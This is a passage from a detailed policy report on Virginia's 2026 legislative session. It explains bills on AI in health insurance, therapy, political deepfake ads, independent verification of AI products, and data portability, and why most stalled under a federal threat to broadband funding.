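Hayes's committee took up SB 586 without a subcommittee hearing. Cardinal News reported that Hayes named it among the bills that might endanger the BEAD money. The committee postponed it by voice vote.

Cardinal News said the bill would stop insurers from relying exclusively on AI, but the Senate had removed that ban three weeks earlier. The House of Delegates agenda for the hearing lists a bill that amended only the law on insurers' business practices. The bill Hayes's committee postponed was therefore a disclosure bill, and the bureau could already demand much of the information it covered.

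Insurers' earlier objections are another possible explanation, since 16 senators had voted against even the weaker version. The same Senate committee had also killed SB 500 in January by a vote of 9 to 6, according to VPAP. That bill would have required notice when insurers denied a request for treatment after using AI tools to review it. It also included broader rules on insurers' approval of treatment, so the vote may have had little to do with AI. Still, insurance bills could fail in Richmond before anyone in the House screened them for federal risk.

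According to Cardinal News, the House committee recommended that the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) study SB 586. But in May, JCOTS presented a list of bills sent for study, and it includes neither SB 586 nor SB 269.

### What the therapy bills allowed

SB 269, from Sen. Barbara Favola, and HB 668, from Del. Michelle Maldonado, began with almost identical texts. Both covered "mental health service providers", a term in existing Virginia law that includes psychologists, counselors, clinical social workers and doctors.

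The original version of the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 269* (2026) would have let therapists use AI for scheduling, billing, therapy notes and referrals. They could also have used it to track clients' progress from anonymized data, if a provider reviewed the analysis. AI could have suggested a treatment plan only if a licensed professional reviewed and approved it.

The bill would have barred therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions, detect clients' emotions or mental states, or engage in "therapeutic communication". It defined this last term broadly enough to include offering reassurance or empathy to a client in distress. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 668* (2026) had the same restrictions.

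A Senate committee loosened SB 269 on 28 January. The version printed the next day allowed AI to assist with therapy itself if the provider took full responsibility. It also allowed AI to communicate therapeutically with clients under "provider oversight" and dropped the ban on detecting emotions. A substitute for HB 668, dated 4 February, made nearly the same changes.

Neither new version defined oversight, so it could have meant monitoring a conversation as it happened or reading the transcript a week later. The difference could be critical for a suicidal client who wrote to the AI at night. The drafters anticipated such conversations, since they added responses to "suicidal or violent ideations" to the definition of therapeutic communication.

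Both versions required therapists to explain the AI's purpose and get the client's consent before using it in a recorded or transcribed session.

The bills would also have barred technology companies, like any other business or person, from offering therapy to Virginians unless a mental health service provider conducted it. A company could not have sold an "AI therapist" that worked without a provider. A general-purpose chatbot that comforted a user probably would not have broken this rule, because the bills exempted self-help materials that did not claim to be therapy. They also exempted religious counseling and peer support.

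According to the Virginia Department of Planning and Budget, Maldonado's HB 669 sought to stop companies from letting chatbots give advice that would count as unlicensed practice of medicine, nursing or certain other professions if a person gave it.

Violations of SB 269 or HB 668 would have carried a civil penalty of up to $10,000. The Department of Health Professions would have investigated complaints and collected the money for the state's general fund.

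### No recorded reason for stopping the therapy bills

SB 269 passed its Senate committee 15 to 0 and the full Senate 39 to 0 on 3 February, according to PRIA's *Mental health service providers; definitions, use of artificial intelligence system, civil penalty* (2026). The next morning, a House subcommittee voted 6 to 4 to table HB 668, although that bill was the looser draft. The full House technology committee continued SB 269 to 2027 by voice vote on 2 March.

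The Virginia House of Delegates recorded these actions without giving reasons. VPM News listed rules on AI in therapy among the session's failed proposals, and Cardinal News included the limits on AI in mental health treatment among the order's "apparent victims". Neither quoted a legislator explaining the decisions on SB 269 or HB 668.

Hayes's other two tests do not explain the outcome well. The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget expected SB 269 to cost little, if anything, and saw no need for a budget amendment. It had reached the same conclusion about HB 668. A conflict with Virginia's consumer privacy law also seems unlikely, because the bills relied on the state's separate rules for health records.

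Nobody submitted written comments on SB 269 for the 2 March hearing, so there are no written objections from therapists, patients or technology companies. Trump's executive order is the most likely remaining explanation, but members may have disliked the bill's vague standard for oversight.

Tabling HB 668 was also slightly odd if the federal threat was the subcommittee's only concern, because at the same meeting it recommended postponing Maldonado's chatbot bill to 2027, which kept that bill available. Members may have seen no need to keep HB 668 because the Senate had just passed a nearly identical bill.

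### Did the order threaten insurance and licensing laws?

States have long regulated both insurance and the health professions. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 left insurance regulation mainly to the states. Under the act, a federal statute generally does not override a state insurance law unless the statute specifically concerns insurance. The Supreme Court has held that the act also frees state insurance laws from the usual limits on burdening interstate commerce. The Justice Department would therefore have had trouble challenging SB 586 on either of the two legal grounds the order names, interstate commerce and existing federal regulations.

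Therapy has no equivalent federal statute, but the Supreme Court upheld state licensing of doctors in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). Virginia could have argued that SB 269 only applied its licensing rules to a new tool. The bill was most open to challenge on free speech grounds, because therapy is mostly conversation.

These traditional powers protected the broadband money much less. States also have broad power over alcohol, but the Court still upheld the drinking-age condition in *Dole*. Virginia's better argument was that the BEAD statute contained no AI condition, and that argument applied equally to every AI bill. The order's exemptions did not mention insurance or professional licensing, and they did not cover the BEAD money.

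Trump had also told the Commerce Department to look for laws that might unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information, and SB 586 resembled these. The original bill would have made insurers publish information about their algorithms, which could have led to a serious dispute over free speech and trade secrets. Reporting to an insurance regulator is far more routine, so the Senate's changes probably reduced the federal risk before Hayes's committee postponed the bill. Hayes's concern about the money is well documented, but he did not explain why this bill would have endangered it.

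Virginia did pass a similar safeguard in the same session. HB 481, from Del. Patrick Hope, requires a licensed physician to review and approve an insurer's denial of prior authorization for treatment. A pharmacist, mental health provider or dentist can do this for some requests if no physician is available. According to PolicyRisk, the House passed the bill 97 to 0, the Senate passed its version 39 to 0, and the House accepted that version 98 to 1. Spanberger signed it, and the rule for prescription drugs took effect on 1 July 2026. The rule for other medical services takes effect on 1 January 2027.

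HB 481 went through the commerce committees of both chambers, not Hayes's committee. It prevents insurers from letting software alone reject these requests. Because it applies to every such refusal, whether or not the insurer used AI, a federal official would struggle to call it an onerous AI law. U.S. Rep. Morgan Griffith, a Republican who represents part of southwestern Virginia, supports the same principle and told Cardinal News that a denial of treatment should get "immediate medical review by a qualified medical professional".

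The new law would help the patient with the MRI only if the doctor had asked the insurer to approve the scan beforehand. It does not cover a refusal to pay after the scan, and it does not require insurers to tell patients that they used AI.

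## The bill on AI in political advertisements

Sen. Saddam Salim's bill on political advertisements got further than his bill on health insurers. It passed the Senate with votes from both parties, and the House technology committee then replaced the labeling rule with a faster way for candidates to sue over defamatory ads. The two chambers never agreed on a text, and the bill died on 14 March, the last day of the session.

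### What the Senate's version required

The version of the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 141* (2026) that passed the Senate would have required a label on certain paid messages containing "synthetic media". The term covered altered recordings that a reasonable person would take for real and that left a fundamentally different impression from the originals. It also covered artificially generated images, audio or video that a reasonable person would mistake for a recording of a real event. The definition did not mention AI. It included convincing fakes made by hand but not obviously artificial AI cartoons.

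The rule covered "electioneering communications", a term from campaign law for paid messages that refer to a clearly identified candidate and reach the relevant voters within 60 days of the candidate's election. For the November 2026 elections, that period would have started in early September. Most ads that federal candidates bought for their own races were exempt.

The label had to state that the message contained altered or artificially generated media and "may present conduct or speech that did not occur". A video or audio ad needed the label at the beginning, and again at the end if it ran longer than five minutes. Written labels had to be in proportion to the size of the ad.

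Only the sponsor, meaning the candidate, committee or person who bought the ad, was liable for a missing label. The State Board of Elections could impose a civil penalty of up to $25,000 in total, no matter how many times the same ad was broadcast. A willful violation was a Class 1 misdemeanor, which in Virginia can mean up to a year in jail. Any registered voter who received an unlabeled ad could also ask a court to stop it, and the court had to give that case priority over all other pending matters.

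Media outlets, internet providers and online platforms would not have been liable for carrying an unlabeled ad, although outlets would have had to check the identity of whoever submitted one. The bill did not cover news reports because it applied only to sponsors of paid messages. It fully exempted satire and parody without defining either.

### The Republican ad and the case for a label

While legislators debated the bill, an AI-made ad from the 5th Congressional District of Virginia Republican Committee was circulating. Jeff Ryer, the state Republican Party chairman, told WHRO that AI made campaign ads cheap and fast to produce and could still get the party's message across. He found nothing objectionable in this ad and thought it was "pretty good". His main defense was that it did not put words in other people's mouths.

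Salim said the bill would not stop such ads and that voters had a right to know when something was not real. Stanley, the Republican who had dismissed the threat to broadband money, worried about AI that manipulates a person's likeness to deliver a message. He expected people would eventually be unable to tell the difference.

Ryer's defense did not apply to everything his party produced. That same month, the Loudoun County Republican Committee posted a fake campaign video of Gov. Abigail Spanberger on X. Thompson (2026) explained in *Fact Check* that an AI tool had animated two still portraits from 2023. In the clip, the fake Spanberger smiled sinisterly and promised never to encroach on the Constitution or take people's guns.

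SB 141 was much narrower than a general duty to disclose AI in politics. It probably would not have covered that video either, because Spanberger had just taken office and was not a candidate in an approaching election. It also would not have covered a Virginians for Fair Maps ad, described by The Daily Signal, in which a likeness of Spanberger burns down a barn. The ad attacked her support for redistricting, and few viewers would have thought she had really burned down a barn. The 5th District ad came in February, too early for the 60-day rule to apply to a candidate in the November elections.

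By June, candidates from both parties were using AI in their ads, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026). Burt Jones, a Republican running for governor of Georgia, used it to show his opponent shoveling money into a furnace. In Texas, Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat, used it to make a crowd look bigger. A rule like Virginia's would have been more useful for Crockett's ad, since viewers could easily believe the crowd was that big.

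### The two House bills

The House had two bills, HB 868 from Del. Rae Cousins, a Democrat, and HB 982 from Del. Tom Garrett, a Republican. HB 982, as posted on LegiScan, has the same label, 60-day period, penalties, voter lawsuits and satire exemption as SB 141. The main difference is that the Senate committee added "video" to the definition of artificially generated media. The House therefore stopped its own bills for some reason other than their being stricter than SB 141.

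According to VPAP, an elections subcommittee voted 6 to 2 on 3 February to recommend HB 868 and 7 to 1 to table HB 982. It probably tabled HB 982 because the two bills were nearly identical. Three days later, the full Committee on Privileges and Elections continued HB 868 to 2027 by voice vote.

*Panel moves bill requiring disclosure when campaigns use synthetic media* (2026), an AI-written summary from Citizen Portal, gives the vote as 8 to 2 and reports that the League of Women Voters supported HB 868. Opponents, including the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, raised constitutional objections and warned that officials could use the law to investigate donors to small nonprofits. Another witness pointed out that campaigns could avoid the rule by posting on free platforms if nobody had paid to produce the content. The subcommittee gave Cousins until Friday to refine the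 language. The full committee postponed the bill that day, and unfinished drafting may have been part of the reason.

### From a label to defamation lawsuits

Salim's bill did better in the Senate, where a committee approved it 9 to 6 on 10 February and the full chamber passed it 34 to 4 on 16 February, according to VPAP's *Political campaign advertisements; synthetic media, penalty* (2026). FastDemocracy lists 14 of the chamber's 19 Republicans among the yes votes. In 2025 the Senate passed the final version of a similar labeling bill by only 22 to 18, according to VPAP, and Youngkin then vetoed it.

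The House elections committee sent SB 141 to Hayes's technology committee on 27 February. On 9 March, the last day for committee action, Hayes's committee replaced the whole text and approved the new version 15 to 6. The new version would have allowed a candidate to ask a court to stop the spread of allegedly defamatory election media in the 30 days before an election. Courts would have had to give these cases priority and consider the public's interest in an informed electorate.

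In *Virginia effort to force disclosure on AI political ads*, Kutner (2026) reports that Hayes told the committee the bill would protect elections and make sure "voters aren't manipulated". The committee also decided to send a letter asking for a study of AI in political ads before the 2027 session. Salim described the new version to Kutner without criticizing it. He said courts would have to give priority to suits over inaccurate information.

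John Coleman, a lawyer at the free speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), told Kutner he was still concerned that the bill encouraged candidates to fight false speech in court when they could answer it with more speech and let voters decide. He also thought the 30-day timeline was unrealistic for the courts. A public figure suing for defamation generally has to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth, which is hard to establish in a few weeks. But the election may be over if the court waits for proper evidence.

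Opponents in the House made a related argument on 12 March. According to Citizen Portal's *Delegates debate and pass bill allowing injunctive relief* (2026), they said the substitute lacked key definitions and would allow "prior restraint", a court order that blocks speech in advance. One delegate called it "Orwellian" and warned that a candidate could use it to silence a private citizen during a campaign. The House passed the substitute 62 to 34.

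The Senate rejected the House's text the same day by 40 to 0, with Salim among those voting no. A chamber normally has to reject the other's changes before the two can negotiate. Three members from each chamber, including Salim, Hayes and Del. Michelle Maldonado, then formed a conference committee. BillTrack50's *Political campaign advertisements; synthetic media, penalty* (2026) lists the outcome two days later as "Failed to Pass from conference" and gives no reason.

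### How a label differs from a ban

Courts usually regard disclosure requirements, such as warning labels, as milder than bans because voters can still see the message. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending but upheld a rule that certain political ads identify who was responsible for them.

However, a labeling requirement still compels speech, and a label about synthetic media goes further than naming a sponsor because it casts doubt on the ad itself. The distinction between requiring a label and banning an ad is also partly a matter of drafting, since SB 141 made it unlawful to sponsor an ad with synthetic media unless the ad carried the label.

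California's AB 2839 barred people from distributing "materially deceptive" digital content about candidates that was likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. It let candidates post fakes of themselves and satirists post parody, but only with a label. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued along with other satirists.

The US District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* on 29 August 2025. Judge John Mendez applied strict scrutiny, under which a law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. He agreed that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, citing robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters not to vote. But he thought the state had narrower options, such as targeting false statements about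 when and where to vote, supporting fact-checking, or letting only candidates who had been harmed sue.

Mendez also rejected the label requirement. The labels had to be so large that they could fill the whole screen, and a compulsory label on parody "would kill the joke". California had argued for the more lenient test that courts apply to campaign finance disclosure. Mendez replied that satire was different and that compelled disclosure required strict scrutiny in any case, though the second point is hard to reconcile with *Citizens United*.

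California appealed in September 2025. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the plaintiffs' brief of March 2026 concerns a different law, AB 2655, which would have made large platforms remove deepfakes of candidates. The appeal may therefore not settle the question of labels.

In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), decided on 30 January during Virginia's session, the US District Court for the District of Hawaii struck down a state law against recklessly distributing deceptive election media. The law let anyone avoid liability by adding a disclaimer, which in a video had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. The court held that this option did not save the law because it still forced speakers to change their message. It also found that answering false claims and teaching people to spot them were less restrictive alternatives,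 although the state's expert had testified that deepfakes spread too fast for these to work.

Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes has survived so far, mostly for procedural reasons. On 9 February 2026, a federal appeals court left it in force during a lawsuit because a state legislator challenging the ban had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that, in a separate case, a judge rejected X's claim that a federal law protecting online platforms overrode the ban, but did not rule on X's free speech claim.

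SB 141 would have been easier to defend than the laws in California and Hawaii. It covered only paid ads close to an election, exempted satire without requiring a label, and treated flattering and hostile fakes alike. Its labels were also smaller. The provision letting any voter who received an ad sue was its weakest, because Mendez had objected to letting almost anyone bring a case. Virginia would also have had to justify making willful failure to label an ad a crime. The California and Hawaii rulings do not bind courts in Virginia, but a judge there could have found them persuasive.

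### What stopped the bill

The immediate cause was the disagreement between the chambers. The House rewrote the bill with five days left, and the conference committee had two days to reconcile a labeling rule with a defamation law. It is less clear why the House dropped the label, because Hayes gave no public reason.

Trump's order may have contributed. It told Commerce to look for unconstitutional disclosure rules, including rules for AI "deployers", and a campaign that used AI to make an ad might count as one. The order did not name election ads among its exemptions. Hayes's substitute probably reduced the risk to the BEAD money, because it replaced the AI label with a remedy for defamation in general.

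Concern about free speech is at least as good an explanation. The substitute resembled Mendez's suggestion that only candidates who had been harmed should be able to sue, and opponents of HB 868 had raised constitutional objections a month earlier. If the broadband money had been Hayes's only concern, his committee could have continued SB 141 to 2027, as it had done with other AI bills. The two explanations also overlap, because a label that violated the First Amendment was the kind of requirement the order told Commerce to look for.

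Despite the order, Maryland's governor approved a bill on election misinformation and deepfakes on 12 May, according to LegiScan's *Election Law* (2026). Maryland and Virginia are in the same federal appeals circuit, so a challenge to Maryland's law could produce a ruling that binds federal courts in Virginia as well.

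## Bills on AI developers and outside verification

Virginia's legislators also considered bills on companies that develop AI models. Del. Cliff Hayes and Sen. Angelia Williams Graves, both Democrats, wanted the state to license "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would check AI products for safety. Sen. Stella Pekarsky wanted developers to disclose more about their models. Sen. Schuyler VanValkenburg, another Democrat, wanted people to be able to move their data between AI services. Only the two verification bills became law, and their final versions just ordered a study.

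### How Virginia would have licensed verifiers

Hayes's HB 797 and Williams Graves's SB 384 began with nearly identical texts. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026), the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA), which manages technology for state agencies, would have licensed organizations to assess AI products against best practices for preventing personal injury and property damage.

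Each applicant would have had to send VITA a detailed plan. A nonprofit that wanted to check whether chatbots encourage self-harm, for example, would have had to:

- define an acceptable level of that risk;
- choose a way to measure it, such as the share of test conversations in which a chatbot gave dangerous advice, and set a target;
- list the safeguards that developers would need; and
- explain how it would audit developers, order corrections and withdraw its approval.

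VITA could have licensed the nonprofit if it was independent of the AI industry and every part of its plan was adequate. If the plan dealt well with self-harm but poorly with violence, the license would have covered only self-harm.

VITA would have had to revoke a nonprofit's license if the nonprofit's plan was misleading, or if the nonprofit seriously departed from the plan, lost its independence or relied on obsolete methods. VITA would also have had to revoke the license if a product the nonprofit had verified caused the kind of harm the verification was supposed to prevent, although VITA could sometimes let the nonprofit fix the problem first. Each nonprofit would have reported to VITA every year, and VITA would have put the reports online without trade secrets and other sensitive details. An advisory council of up to 12 people, who could not work for AI companies or invest in them, would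 have helped VITA judge the applicants.

The main difference between the bills was that HB 797 excluded systems that companies were still developing or researching, while the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) did not.

### A seal of approval but no protection in court

Neither bill required developers to have their products verified or gave verified developers any protection in lawsuits. The benefit of verification was mostly to their reputation. Citizen Portal's *Subcommittee backs substitute for HB 7 97* (2026), an AI-written summary of a hearing on 2 February, reports that Hayes expected companies to display a seal showing that they met higher safety standards. Brad Kutner compared the idea to Better Business Bureau certification in his May report for WVTF.

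A verified developer sued for negligence could probably have offered the verification as evidence of reasonable care, but a court could still have ruled against the developer. The original version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, went further and would have given developers certified by similar bodies a defense in some lawsuits. A later House version of Virginia's HB 797 would have protected only the state and its officials from lawsuits, so a person injured by a verified product could not have sued VITA for licensing a careless verifier.

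The lack of legal protection for approved products made the bills easier to defend, since a private body's approval would not have taken away an injured person's rights. It also gave developers less reason to pay for a demanding assessment.

### The case for private verifiers and the risk of lenient ones

Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, backed HB 797. Ross Grogg, a consultant speaking for Fathom at the February hearing, praised the bill for providing expert oversight in real time and said Fathom was pursuing similar plans in other states, according to Citizen Portal. That month Fathom held a workshop in Paris on how to build a market for independent verification. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* lists the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, a leading proponent of "regulatory markets" for AI, as the workshop's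 keynote speaker.

The main argument for private verifiers is that AI changes too fast for ordinary regulation and that governments lack the technical skill to keep up. A speaker named Mansbach made this case at an event summarized in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*. Under Fathom's proposal, the government would authorize the verifiers, who would judge products by their results. The verifiers could update their tests without waiting for legislators to amend a law.

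This argument has some force in Virginia, where JCOTS later acknowledged that no state agency had the expertise to oversee AI companies. But the same lack of expertise would have made it hard for VITA to supervise the verifiers. Under the bill, each applicant would have proposed its own definition of acceptable risk, and VITA would have had to decide whether that definition was good enough, although Citizen Portal describes the state as setting the safety targets.

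Developers might choose lenient verifiers, since they would pick the organization that assessed their product and would probably pay for the assessment. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could switch agencies. Hayes told the subcommittee that VITA could license several organizations. Competition among them might have lowered prices, but it would also have let developers look for the most lenient one.

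Under the bills, VITA would have written rules on verifiers' funding, boards and conflicts of interest. But the bills did not define independence from the AI industry or say whether a verifier could depend on developers' fees. If VITA had banned such fees, it is unclear who else would have paid for verification.

The rule on harm gave verifiers a strong reason to be strict, because they could lose their license over one serious failure. It could also have discouraged them from assessing the riskiest products, or encouraged them to cover only very narrowly defined risks.

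The original bills also let a verifier loosen its tests after VITA had approved them. A Senate committee partly fixed this on 28 January. Its version of SB 384, published by the Virginia General Assembly, required verifiers to tell VITA in writing about any change that could affect a product's risk. VITA then had 180 days to object. The verifier could apparently have used the weaker test in the meantime, but it might have had to reassess the products it had approved.

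### Griffin's argument about fifty sets of rules

Del. Timothy Griffin, a Republican, opposed HB 797 in the House technology committee's Communications Subcommittee. He argued that fifty states taking fifty approaches to AI would be unwise, according to All Virginia News' *Virginia Delegate Opposes House Bill 797 on AI Over Competitiveness Fears* (2026). He saw an international arms race in AI and expected states that added their own rules to fall behind in attracting investment. He also said a major federal package had already begun to set some boundaries.

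All Virginia News published this account on 12 November without saying when Griffin spoke. He almost certainly did so on 2 February, the only day on which the subcommittee acted on HB 797. The Virginia House of Delegates recorded a vote of 8 to 2 to approve a new version of the bill, with Griffin and Del. Justin Pence against. (Citizen Portal gives the vote as 6 to 2, and also gets Hayes's first name wrong.)

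Griffin also complained that ice on Richmond's streets had stopped him from walking from his hotel that morning. He blamed poor management and doubted that government could handle something as complicated as AI.

There is no record of a direct reply to Griffin, but Hayes described the plan at the hearing as voluntary and market-driven. That is a good answer to much of the complaint about competitiveness, because developers could have ignored the scheme. The complaint would have applied much better to HB 2094, the vetoed 2025 bill, which imposed mandatory duties on developers. There was also no national safety standard for HB 797 to conflict with.

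Still, a voluntary scheme can become hard to avoid if customers or insurers expect the seal. If many states then created their own seals, a company might have to have the same product assessed several times. TechNet and the Information Technology Industry Council, two trade groups, warned in written testimony that the bill could create a patchwork of standards, raise costs and duplicate the work of international standards bodies, according to Citizen Portal.

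Another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, called HB 797 a "broad, mandatory" verification regime in the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for 02/02/2026 Communications, Technology and Innovation* (2026). "Mandatory" was wrong even for the original bill, which required verifiers to get a license but did not require developers to use them. The House later made this explicit by adding a clause stating that no developer had to seek verification.

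The full technology committee approved the bill 18 to 4 later that morning. Pence switched his vote to yes on the House floor two weeks later, while Griffin voted no again.

### How a licensing plan became a study

The Senate turned its bill into a study first, while the House was still advancing Hayes's licensing plan. The dates below come from the bills' texts, FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026), and BillTrack50's *Joint Commission on Technology and Science; artificial intelligence; independent verification organizations* (2026).

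| Date in 2026 | HB 797 (Hayes) | SB 384 (Williams Graves) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January | Filed as a licensing bill | Filed as a licensing bill |
| 28 January | | Senate technology committee revises the licensing plan |
| 2 February | House technology committee approves licensing, 18–4 | |
| 4 February | | Senate finance committee replaces licensing with a study |
| 6 February | | Study bill crosses over to the House |
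| 9 February | House Appropriations Committee approves licensing, 22–0 | |
| 16 February | House passes licensing, 79–19 | |
| 25 February | Senate technology committee replaces licensing with the study, 15–0 | |
| 9 March | Senate passes the study, 40–0 | |
| 10 March | House accepts the study, 84–14 | |
| 8 April | Gov. Abigail Spanberger signs it | Spanberger signs it |

The finance committee's substitute for SB 384 (Virginia General Assembly) removed the provisions on licenses, the advisory council and annual reports. It kept only the idea of checking AI products against best practices, as a subject for JCOTS to evaluate. A Senate committee considered the same study text for HB 797 on 24 February (Virginia General Assembly draft), and that text remained the core of both laws, Chapter 425 (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026) and Chapter 426 (Virginia General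 Assembly, *Chapter 426*).

Hayes told Kutner in May that he had turned his bill into a study because Trump's order threatened Virginia's broadband money. He said $1.48 billion was at stake, the state's entire BEAD allocation. This is one of the few cases where a sponsor publicly cited the order as the reason for a particular change to a bill.

The dates only partly support Hayes's explanation. He filed the licensing bill more than a month after Trump signed the order, and voted for that version on 2 February and again on 16 February. He may have thought at first that a voluntary scheme was safe. Between those votes, the White House sent its letter calling Utah's AI bill "unfixable". On 23 February, a day before the study text for HB 797 appeared, Hayes told his committee to postpone bills that might endanger the money. His account fits the later stages of HB 797 fairly well, but it does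 not explain why the Senate finance committee had already rewritten SB 384.

Cost is the most obvious explanation. The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget estimated that HB 797 would need $1 million from the state's general fund to start the program. Running it would cost another $860,000 in the first year, rising to almost $1.4 million by the 2031 budget year. License fees were supposed to cover the running costs eventually, but VITA would not have collected any for about a year.

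The $860,000 estimate may have been too high. More than half of it was for reviewing 20 "medium to high-risk" AI projects at about $25,000 each. These seem to have been projects in VITA's registry of AI uses, although under the bill, private organizations would have assessed products. The department also budgeted $60,000 a year for the advisory council, even though its members would have been reimbursed only for their expenses.

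On 6 February, the Virginia Department of Planning and Budget repeated the same figures for a House substitute. House appropriators approved the licensing plan anyway, and their version let VITA accept gifts and private funds to pay for it (Virginia General Assembly text of 9 February). Outside funding might have saved taxpayers money, but the text did not ban donations from AI companies, even though verifiers were supposed to be independent of that industry.

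HB 797 probably posed little risk to the broadband money. It put no duties on developers that did not volunteer, and a federal official would have struggled to call an optional seal "onerous". But the bill would have failed Hayes's test on cost unless the budget provided for it. The Senate finance committee gave no reason for its change, and it may have been worried about both the broadband money and the bill's cost.

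### The study and the missing report

The two laws told JCOTS to consider six matters:

- the nature and size of the risks from AI products used in Virginia;
- whether there were measurable ways to determine those risks;
- existing standards for reducing them;
- current methods for judging whether such standards work;
- how other states assess AI products; and
- what a verification system would cost.

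If JCOTS recommended creating such a system, it also had to consider whether licensing verifiers was feasible and whether VITA or another agency could manage it. The second question on the list may be the hardest, because a verifier can count how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice in a set of tests, but that count may be a poor guide to long conversations with real users, as JCOTS found in its own study of chatbots.

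The Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), an amendment in the budget negotiators' report, added $25,000 to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science's funding for the study. That was about what the planning department had expected VITA to spend reviewing a single AI project. In May the commission planned to hire a university to support the research.

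The report was due on 1 November 2026, but JCOTS does not appear to have published it by early December. So there are no public findings yet on whether verification would work, and no recommendation on whether to revive Hayes's licensing plan.

### The FAIR AI Act

Pekarsky's SB 365, the Fostering Access, Innovation, and Responsibility in Artificial Intelligence Act, would have required the developer of a "base" AI model to disclose certain facts about the AI system in its terms of service, according to a summary in JCOTS's meeting packet. The disclosure would have had to be conspicuous and easy for users to find. The act would have taken effect on 1 July 2027.

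Terms of service are an odd place for information that legislators want people to notice, because few users read them. The disclosures might still have helped journalists, researchers and businesses compare models.

SB 365 would also have created a FAIR AI Enforcement Fund to help state agencies act against the misuse of AI, bias and "workforce disruption". A disclosure rule does little if nobody has the money to check compliance, a common problem that the fund could have helped with. But misuse, bias and job losses are very different problems, and a rule about terms of service would not have addressed most of them.

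The third part of the bill would have limited the defenses available in lawsuits and criminal cases to anyone accused of developing, modifying or deploying an AI system that caused harm. The wording resembles a California law, AB 316, which stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. If Pekarsky's bill had the same purpose, a company could not have escaped responsibility by blaming its chatbot, but it could still have argued that the chatbot did not cause the injury or that the company had taken reasonable care.

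Del. Joshua Thomas sponsored HB 713, a House bill with the same name. The Chamber of Progress objected that the bill raised concerns about liability, disclosure and enforcement without clearly addressing gaps in existing law. Hayes's committee sent HB 713 to the House Appropriations Committee on 9 February. Two days later, a subcommittee there voted 5 to 0 to table it, according to the Virginia House of Delegates. The subcommittee also tabled HB 669, Del. Michelle Maldonado's bill on chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, that day.

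The House recorded no reason for tabling HB 713. The bill cleared Hayes's committee but failed in one that deals with the budget, so his committee was not the only obstacle for AI bills. The Utah letter could not have influenced the decision, because the White House sent it the next day.

The order is still a plausible part of the explanation. Pekarsky's bill matched the order's targets much more closely than the verification bills did, because it would have required developers to disclose information and funded enforcement against bias. It may also be the bill that Pekarsky said the broadband threat helped stop.

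Legislators sent SB 365 to JCOTS. In May, JCOTS planned only to give Pekarsky and the commission a "resource brief" listing the interested parties, the main considerations and recent research. For the chatbot bills, it planned to expand its 2025 "snapshot" of AI chatbots.

On 2 February, the day it approved HB 797, Hayes's committee continued HB 1521 to 2027 by voice vote. The bill, from Del. Wren Williams, a Republican, would have established rights in "digital property and technology resources", given some companies legal safe harbors and overridden local regulation. It would also have required risk management policies where AI controlled critical infrastructure. Those policies may have worried some members, but the bill was otherwise close to what Trump wanted because it limited local rules. Its delay therefore suggests that the committee was not just postponing regulation.

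### Moving data between AI services

VanValkenburg's SB 85 concerned competition as much as AI. It would have amended the Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act to require social media platforms and operators of AI models to provide "interoperability interfaces", technical connections that let users send data to another company's service. Like SB 365, it would have taken effect on 1 July 2027.

The bill covered a person's "social graph", roughly the record of whom they are connected to on a social network, and "contextual data" associated with AI systems. For a chatbot, contextual data could include what it had stored about a user's preferences and earlier conversations, depending on the bill's definition.

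People who have used a chatbot for a year may hesitate to switch because a new one would have no information about their work or habits. Rival companies could attract them more easily if they could transfer that information. Virginia's privacy law already lets people obtain a copy of the data they have given a company, but that copy is of little use if the next service cannot read it. Utah passed a similar law for social media in 2025.

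The main difficulty is privacy. A social graph contains information about a user's friends, who may not want a new company to have it. A chatbot's memory can include medical problems or family conflicts, and a careless user might send all of it to an untrustworthy app. Legislators would have needed to write clear rules on who could receive the data and who was responsible if it leaked.

These questions also made SB 85 a natural subject for Hayes's test on the privacy law, although the bill would have amended that law, so legislators could have resolved any conflict in the bill itself. The federal risk is harder to judge. The bill would have required AI companies to build and maintain new connections, and none of the order's exemptions clearly covered it, but it did not address bias or the content of AI answers.

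SB 85 passed the Senate and died in the House. Legislators sent it, like SB 365, to JCOTS for a short resource brief.

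## Bills on AI in police work, state agencies and schools

Legislators also considered bills on how Virginia's police, agencies and schools use AI. These should have been the session's AI bills least likely to draw federal opposition, because Trump's order told his advisers to leave a state government's use of AI to the states, and the White House repeated that exemption in its March framework. The exemption did not formally protect the BEAD money, but a federal official would have had little reason to call a rule for Virginia's employees a burden on the AI industry.

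The order's exemption refers to "state government", but most police officers and teachers in Virginia work for local bodies, so it was unclear whether the exemption covered them. The March framework mentions law enforcement and public education, which suggests that the White House did not mean to exclude local services, but it came out too late to reassure legislators during the session.

### AI in criminal investigations

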